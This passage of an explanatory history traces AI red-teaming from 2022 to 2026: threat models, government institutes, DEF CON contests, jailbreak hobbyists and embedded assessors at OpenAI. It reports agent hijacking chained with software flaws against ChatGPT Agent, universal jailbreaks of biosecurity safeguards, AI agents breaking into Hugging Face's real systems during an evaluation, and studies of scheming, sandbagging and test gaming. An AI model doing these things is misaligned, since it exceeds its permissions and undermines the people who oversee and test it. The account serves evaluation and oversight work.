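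This procedure was closer to a security red team's than the crowdworker study had been. Critics from computer security complained that AI red-teamers rarely specified an attacker, but Anthropic's biosecurity testers started with a threat model. Threat modelling, the most recognisable part of security method, entered the company's red-teaming along with its work on catastrophic harm. It may have come directly from security, or from biosecurity experts, who have long had to consider who might make a weapon and what would stop them.

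### From "what will it say?" to "what could it enable?"

The weapons tests and the biosecurity work measured how much a model's answers would help an attacker, which the first red-team studies had not done. If a chatbot gave a confident answer to someone asking how to make a dangerous substance, a crowdworker in 2022 would probably have counted that as a successful attack. A chemist would also ask whether the answer was correct and complete, whether the person could have found it with a search engine, and whether they had the skill and equipment to use it. Instructions that wouldn't work give an attacker very little help, even though the model behaved badly by providing them.

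Someone might ask twenty innocent-looking questions about equipment, suppliers and laboratory technique, and combine the answers into a plan. A tester who judged each answer separately might find nothing wrong. Anthropic made the related point that one alarming answer is not enough to cause real harm, because a model has to help reliably with many parts of a task.

Finding out what a model enables requires comparing what people can do with it and without it. GPT-4's testers made a simple comparison when they timed their research with the model against research with a search engine. This testing also requires specialists, and often secrecy, because a detailed account of the most useful answers could help an attacker. The secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check the results.

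The older question of whether a model's output is harmful in itself still mattered. An insult does harm when someone reads it, even if it enables nothing further, and a biased answer can do harm even if the user could have found the same prejudice elsewhere. OpenAI kept testing for both. At Anthropic, a separate team formed to work on the newer question of what a model's output enables people to do.

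### The Frontier Red Team

Logan Graham joined Anthropic part-time in 2022. He had a doctorate in machine learning from Oxford and had worked on AI policy for the British government. He had argued to the company that society needed to find out quickly what serious risks AI would pose. Anthropic soon hired him full-time to build its Frontier Red Team, which had 11 people by December 2024, according to Mint.

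The team tested for three main kinds of danger: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. In October 2024 a team member, Newton Cheng, started a thousand copies of a new version of Claude and instructed each to break into a simulated computer or website. This was fairly similar to the work of a security red team, except that Anthropic was testing the attacker rather than the target. If a copy succeeded, Anthropic learned what a criminal might do with Claude.

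Graham had come from machine learning and government policy rather than computer security or trust and safety. His reasons for starting the team are close to those of existential-safety researchers, but Anthropic usually described the work as protecting national security. The team was testing for both the danger of a terrorist with a biological weapon and the danger of an AI escaping human control, and the description fits the first better than the second.

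### How independent were the outsiders?

Outside testers depended on the companies for access. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* discussed how outsiders might audit a model during a staged release, and warned that an auditor who published unflattering results might fear losing early access to the next model. The paper suggested that a neutral board should choose who got access. OpenAI and Anthropic instead chose their own testers for GPT-4 and Claude.

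Ahmad and three colleagues answer some of this criticism in their 2024 white paper. They say independent experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". Outsiders also bring knowledge that a company lacks, for instance of medicine or a region's politics, and find new risks or ways round existing safeguards. All four had worked on GPT-4's evaluation, and Ahmad had led the expert red-teaming, so they knew the process well but were describing their own programme.

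The claim about independence is the least convincing of these. OpenAI's teams usually drew up the initial plan for what outsiders should test, because they knew the new model best, although the experts could broaden it. OpenAI also decided which version to give them and what to do about their findings. A chemist with no stake in the company might still give an honest opinion, but couldn't insist on testing something else or make the company act on the result.

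On access, Ahmad and colleagues have a better case. They point out that no single version of a model suits every test.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What it can do before OpenAI trains it to refuse | Abilities that later training adds, and how the product will behave |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses harmful requests | How well the complete product is protected |
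| Unreleased model with most safeguards | Whether filters around the model work | Some monitoring and enforcement against abusive users |
| Released product | How all the protections work together | The chance to find faults before the public does |

This explains why OpenAI might reasonably have given GPT-4's testers early versions, but not why ARC couldn't also test the final version or fine-tune the model. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deeper access might help in searching thoroughly for a model's abilities, but they consider the usual levels of access effective for assessing the risks of release. OpenAI's earlier statement about ARC suggests that this access was not enough to assess the risk of self-copying, at least.

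The companies also had reasons beyond self-interest to limit access. Testers might leak a new way around the safeguards, and those with their own research or businesses could gain an unfair advantage by seeing a model early. Testing also takes time and money, and reading disturbing material can harm testers. Ahmad and colleagues expected the work to become harder as models improved, because testers would need more knowledge to judge the answers.

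OpenAI responded to the complaint that it had recruited too narrow a group. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could hold spoken conversations, it worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. In some tests the model unexpectedly began imitating the user's voice, a problem relevant to both fraud and ethics. OpenAI used recordings from this wider group to build a check that detected when the voice changed, and to test whether the model worked equally well with different accents.

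The white paper also shows OpenAI moving towards the security method. Ahmad and colleagues recommend asking, before an exercise, who or what poses a risk and to whom. They cite guidance on threat modelling from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. They also thank Michael Feffer and Borhane Blili-Hamelin for advice, both of whom had criticised red-teaming or co-written criticism of it. By 2024, OpenAI's red-teaming drew on several traditions, which had continued to influence it after the company began the practice.

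More testers and better planning would not settle who decides whether to release a model. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, told Mint that without "hard constraints" a company could easily talk itself into cutting its tests short to keep up with competitors. Responding to this kind of concern, Graham said he had never felt a conflict between Anthropic's finances and its safety promises. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who worries about catastrophe, doubted that anyone yet had a safe and effective way to test such systems. If he was right, even a fully independent tester would not have known how to test them.

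Anthropic had by then made a more definite promise than OpenAI had made for GPT-4. Under its October 2024 policy, the company would delay a release until it had suitable protections if tests showed that the model was close to certain dangerous abilities, such as giving significant help with a biological weapon. It had earlier delayed its first model for further safety testing, then released it in early 2023. But the October policy was voluntary, and the Frontier Red Team reported to Anthropic's own leaders and board. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that red-teaming needed thresholds set by people outside the company and a way to hold developers accountable for the risks testers found.

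## Which traditions shaped the practice after 2023?

In 2023, governments began to expect labs to red-team their models, which a few had already been doing by choice. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the White House that their own staff and independent experts would test new models before release. Public officials, hackers and hobbyists soon took part too, and brought their own ideas about what a red team should look for.

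### What governments asked for

The White House commitments were voluntary and covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies agreed to pay particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, models that control physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. Self-copying was a concern of existential-safety researchers, and it appeared in this government document only months after ARC, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for it.

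President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, officially defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". The word "vulnerabilities" comes from computer security, but the first flaws listed in the order were harmful or discriminatory outputs, so tests for fairness now counted as red-teaming.

The order also required companies that trained very large models, using more than 10²⁶ calculations, to report their red-team results to the government. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance, the companies had to report any results on a short list of dangers, which included biological weapons and self-copying. The list left out discrimination, which was part of the order's definition of red-teaming. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

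The European Union's AI Act is still law, and since August 2025 it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Providers must look for "systemic risks", and the Act's preamble gives examples. The table sorts the harms in each text by the closest tradition.

| Text | AI ethics research | Security, and trust and safety | Existential safety | Claimed by more than one |
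|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Bias, discrimination | Cyberattacks | Self-copying | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; control of physical equipment |
| Executive order, definition | Discriminatory outputs | Vulnerabilities, misuse | None by name | Harmful outputs, unforeseen behaviour |
| Executive order, first reporting duty | None | Software exploits | Self-copying | Biological weapons, influence on real or virtual events |
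| EU AI Act, preamble | Bias, discrimination, loss of privacy | Cyberattacks, illegal content | Self-copying, loss of control | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; disinformation |

The American list probably influenced the European one. Both include unusual items, such as self-copying and the control of physical systems, in similar wording, and the European legislators wrote that "international approaches" had identified these risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help companies comply. Every signatory must assess the risks from weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bias isn't one of those four, although signatories still have to consider risks to fundamental rights.

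None of these texts specified a test result that would bar a release. But the EU Act lets the Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which goes further than the American documents did.

Red-teaming continued after Trump rescinded the executive order. Months later, OpenAI had outside teams test GPT-5 for hacking, deception, and the ability to work independently for long periods and plan laboratory experiments. Specialists had also come to expect such testing. In a survey cited in *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), 98% of leading experts agreed that labs building very advanced AI should take precautions such as external red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities.

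### Hackers and ethicists at DEF CON

Three weeks after the White House announced the commitments, visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas attacked chatbots from eight developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. The event, which the White House had promoted in May, took place in the conference's AI Village, which specialists in AI and security run. They organised it with SeedAI, a non-profit that tries to widen access to AI, and Humane Intelligence, which Rumman Chowdhury had co-founded after running Twitter's bias bounty at DEF CON two years earlier.

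Each contestant had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 challenges, without knowing which company's chatbot was replying. Contestants sent their best conversations to judges, who awarded points. The format resembled the competitions that hackers hold to practise breaking into computers. One challenge, getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number, was a simple security test. In others, contestants tried to elicit discriminatory statements or false claims about the law. The organisers had based the exercise partly on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a 2022 document about discrimination, privacy and related harms.

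Some attacks required only patience. Bloomberg reported that Kennedy Mays, a 21-year-old student, got a chatbot to agree that 9 + 10 = 21. The chatbot first went along with the sum as an inside joke, then stated it without qualification after several more messages.

According to the organisers' 2024 report on the DEF CON event, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the chatbots, and the judges accepted 2,702 (15.5%) as successful attacks. Anthropic's 2022 study involved about a seventh as many people but more than twice as many attacks. The DEF CON event therefore gained more from the variety of its testers than from the amount of testing. The 15.5% is a poor measure of the chatbots' safety because contestants picked their own challenges and had little time.

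The organisers also found that successful attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A user who gives a chatbot a false premise in good faith may get a false answer, just as an attacker would. This supports the ethics researchers' view that a red team should consider people who mean no harm, although the evidence comes from a contest in which people attacked the models deliberately.

DEF CON's 2024 contest was closer to ordinary security work. The organisers invited people to report flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 495 took part. A panel representing the institute decided whether each report showed that the model's documentation needed to change, and paid for those that did. The contest treated a flaw as a difference between what a developer had said publicly about a model and what the model did, so a report of bias could qualify on the same terms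 as a report of a security hole.

### People who attacked chatbots unasked

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many people began attacking it uninvited. That December and the following January, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, and they reported the results in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They started with the most prominent participants in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. Their interviewees included a penetration tester, several academics, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

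Inie and colleagues chose the word "red-teaming" only after analysing their interviews, and defined the activity as manual, non-malicious and "limit-seeking". The people they interviewed shared their discoveries and built on one another's, with what the researchers call an "alchemist mindset". They did it mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and partly out of concern about harm. The researchers counted 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

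The finding that attackers meant no harm may partly reflect how the researchers found them. A fraudster who had discovered a useful trick would have had good reason not to post it on Twitter or explain it in a recorded interview.

These people influenced the labs, though they weren't red-teamers in the narrower sense. Inie and colleagues write that a few prolific users' collections of attacks became a resource for the developers, who urgently needed red-teamers of their own. Such attacks are usually called jailbreaks, a word iPhone hobbyists had used for removing Apple's restrictions from their phones. Some methods that red teams used after 2022 therefore came from people with no particular connection to ethics, existential safety or professional security.

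### One word for four jobs

By 2025, companies and governments were using "red-teaming" for four rather different jobs, which often needed different specialists.

| Job | What testers try to find | Closest tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Content testing | Insults, falsehoods, illegal material or bad advice | Trust and safety, AI ethics research |
| Product security | A way for an attacker to take control of the product or steal data | Computer security |
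| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Whether a model could help someone do grave harm | Biosecurity, computer security, existential safety |
| Alignment testing | Whether a model works against its developers' intentions | Existential safety |

Content testing is the most direct continuation of the red-teaming that DeepMind and Anthropic described in 2022. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it, including red-teamers, moderators of AI-generated content and product managers. Only six worked inside technology companies. The others whose employers the researchers describe worked for universities, independent red-teaming firms or government projects. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience.

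Ren and colleagues found that red teams often overlooked subtle harms to vulnerable users until after release, partly because few of them studied how people would use the product. They also describe resistance and inertia within the organisations, and the marginalisation of vulnerable red-teamers. The study can't show how common content testing is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had dealt with harmful AI content and turned away two who tested AI for textile factories. For their list of harms, Chinese testers can also draw on the government's ban on chatbots producing certain political material, a source American labs don't have.

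### Government testers

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, later reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models. NIST said that under the agreements the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

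Existential-safety researchers held senior posts at both institutes. Paul Christiano, who had made the argument about worst-case failures and founded ARC, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who had supervised DeepMind's red-teaming study, became chief scientist of the British one.

In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute says it works with developers to help governments understand AI's risks and to help companies make their systems more secure. Neither aim excludes the concerns of ethics researchers, but after the change of name it was not obvious where those concerns fit.

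OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent that year, a product that carries out tasks for its user on websites and other computer systems. The CAISI team found two new vulnerabilities in the software but at first thought other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting them. The team then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into.

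OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Security specialists had complained that companies often can't repair the faults red teams find in AI, but this attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which may explain the quick fix. A tester who only typed questions into a chatbot would have had little chance of finding it, and so would a network specialist who ignored the AI. Of the government tests that companies have described, this one comes closest to a traditional security exercise.

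The British institute tested whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop someone from using its models to make a biological weapon. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards across many questions. OpenAI gave them versions of its models with some safeguards removed, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations for danger. It also turned off the system that would normally have banned the testers.

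OpenAI and the institute worked in rounds from May 2025, with OpenAI strengthening the safeguards and the testers trying again. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end of the most intensive period, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This description comes from OpenAI, although it attributes the view that the safeguards had become much stronger to the institute.

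The testers in this exercise took their choice of danger from biosecurity, and their method from computer security and research on attacking machine learning. They also had something like a threat model, since they had a particular misuse in mind and considered what an outsider without their privileges could do.

Close cooperation did not always let the institute check the final product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that British testers found a universal jailbreak for the model's safeguards against cyberattacks after six hours of expert red-teaming. OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak, and its own outside testers agreed, but the institute could not verify the final version. ARC had a similar problem with GPT-4 three years earlier.

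### A prize for finding deception

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone could download and modify. A company can't take back or monitor a model once people have copied it, so someone could remove the safeguards with further training. Before the release, OpenAI tried this itself on the larger model to see whether it would become dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the experiment's methods and made 17 recommendations.

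OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new faults in the two models. It was particularly interested in five kinds:

- cheating on a task by satisfying its literal terms or its scoring system
- deception and hidden motives
- deliberately doing badly on a test, or behaving differently because the model has recognised the test
- misuse of tools and leaks of data
- manipulation of the model's written reasoning

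Most of these are alignment problems. Cheating on a task, for instance, resembles an example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which an imaginary cleaning robot covers up a mess. Tool misuse and data leaks would also interest a computer security team.

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, pointed out that OpenAI had not emphasised sexual material involving children, harmful misinformation, or emotional attachments to chatbots that could end in tragedy. Jen Weedon had led red-teaming at the games company Niantic and worked for more than 15 years in trust and safety and related fields. Because OpenAI asked for faults nobody had reported before, contestants had little reason to show that known faults were still there.

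A prize is arguably a sensible way to look for unknown faults, and a company can test for known ones more cheaply itself. Weedon partly accepted this. She praised OpenAI for inviting the public to help, and thought it important to look beyond content moderation as models became more capable. But she said it was unclear which faults OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the company left out child abuse material because it had the problem under control or because it cared more about deception.

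Weedon also distinguished a vulnerability from a harm. A model that hides its reasoning has a vulnerability, but who gets hurt as a result is a separate question. Existential-safety researchers would answer that a model that deceives its developers could eventually harm everyone, and that by the time anyone could identify a victim, it might be too late to correct the fault. The disagreement is partly about evidence, since trust-and-safety staff can count existing victims, while researchers who fear an AI catastrophe have to argue from what models do in tests.

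### Assessors inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which brought alignment to the front of public debate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. Greenblatt said this analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

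In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent assessors "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Later that month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The 2023 commitments had promised outside testing of models, and the accord also called for outsiders to assess the companies' safety practices.

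On 16 November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an agreement with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

| Assessor | Origin | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Founded in 2023 to test for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers | Find out whether OpenAI's models do this and whether the company would notice |
| METR | Formerly ARC's evaluations group | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
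| Transluce | Non-profit founded in 2024 by Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, two AI researchers | Examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Company founded in 2024 to study the inner workings of models | Monitor training and help OpenAI's researchers correct faults |

Earlier testers had mostly questioned a finished or nearly finished model from outside. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this is no longer enough, because the danger also depends on how a company uses and controls its models internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, as each assessment requires. This is much more access than ARC had for GPT-4, and it makes possible something like the inspection of a model's inner workings that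 Christiano proposed in 2018.

Researchers connected with existential safety now dominate this part of red-teaming. METR came from Christiano's non-profit, Apollo was founded to study a danger that existential-safety researchers had described, and Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. None of the four organisations began in content moderation or AI ethics, although Transluce also studies child safety and manipulation.

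The four organisations' position in 2026 is poor evidence about where red-teaming came from. Three of them didn't exist when DeepMind and Anthropic published their studies in 2022, and the red teams in those studies spent most of their effort on insults, private information and similar failures. OpenAI also chose its assessors just after its agents had broken into another company. If the scandal had been about a chatbot that encouraged children to hurt themselves, OpenAI might well have chosen specialists in child protection, and a historian judging by the assessors would have reached a different conclusion about the origins of the same practice.

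### Doubts about the assessors' independence

Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow tasks and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the four really seemed able to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asked listeners to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

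The assessors did not claim to have the access Altman had promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The six-week pilot starts in early December, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the public report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Outsiders may most need to know about those models, since GovAI's argument for embedded assessment was about internal use.

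Other terms strengthen Transluce's position. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can publicly list which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of the work, in a longer project for which six people will work at the company for four months. These rights let readers know what an assessor couldn't see and give its conclusions less weight as a result.

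That is an improvement on METR's review of gpt-oss-120b, which METR could publish only after OpenAI had approved the text. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the new terms. Under them, OpenAI may have Apollo remove confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

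Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. thezvi's post also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire the year before. A company that sells its services to AI developers has more to lose from offending them than a university researcher does, though none of this shows that Goodfire's researchers will hide a bad result.

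Mother Jones argued that an investigation is not independent if its subject has the final say over much of what the investigators examine. The magazine disclosed that its parent company was suing OpenAI over copyright, which gave it an interest in the matter, but the terms published by Transluce and Apollo support much of its criticism. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

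OpenAI answered that the industry had no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who had led the expert red-teaming of GPT-4 and was now responsible for OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

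Testing would remain scientifically difficult even with complete access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that testing several agents working together instead of one model adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess".

thezvi observed that none of the first four assessments would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, a question that matters to all the traditions. OpenAI and Transluce plan to begin a second assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks, and Transluce would receive information on how test results affect the decision to release a model.
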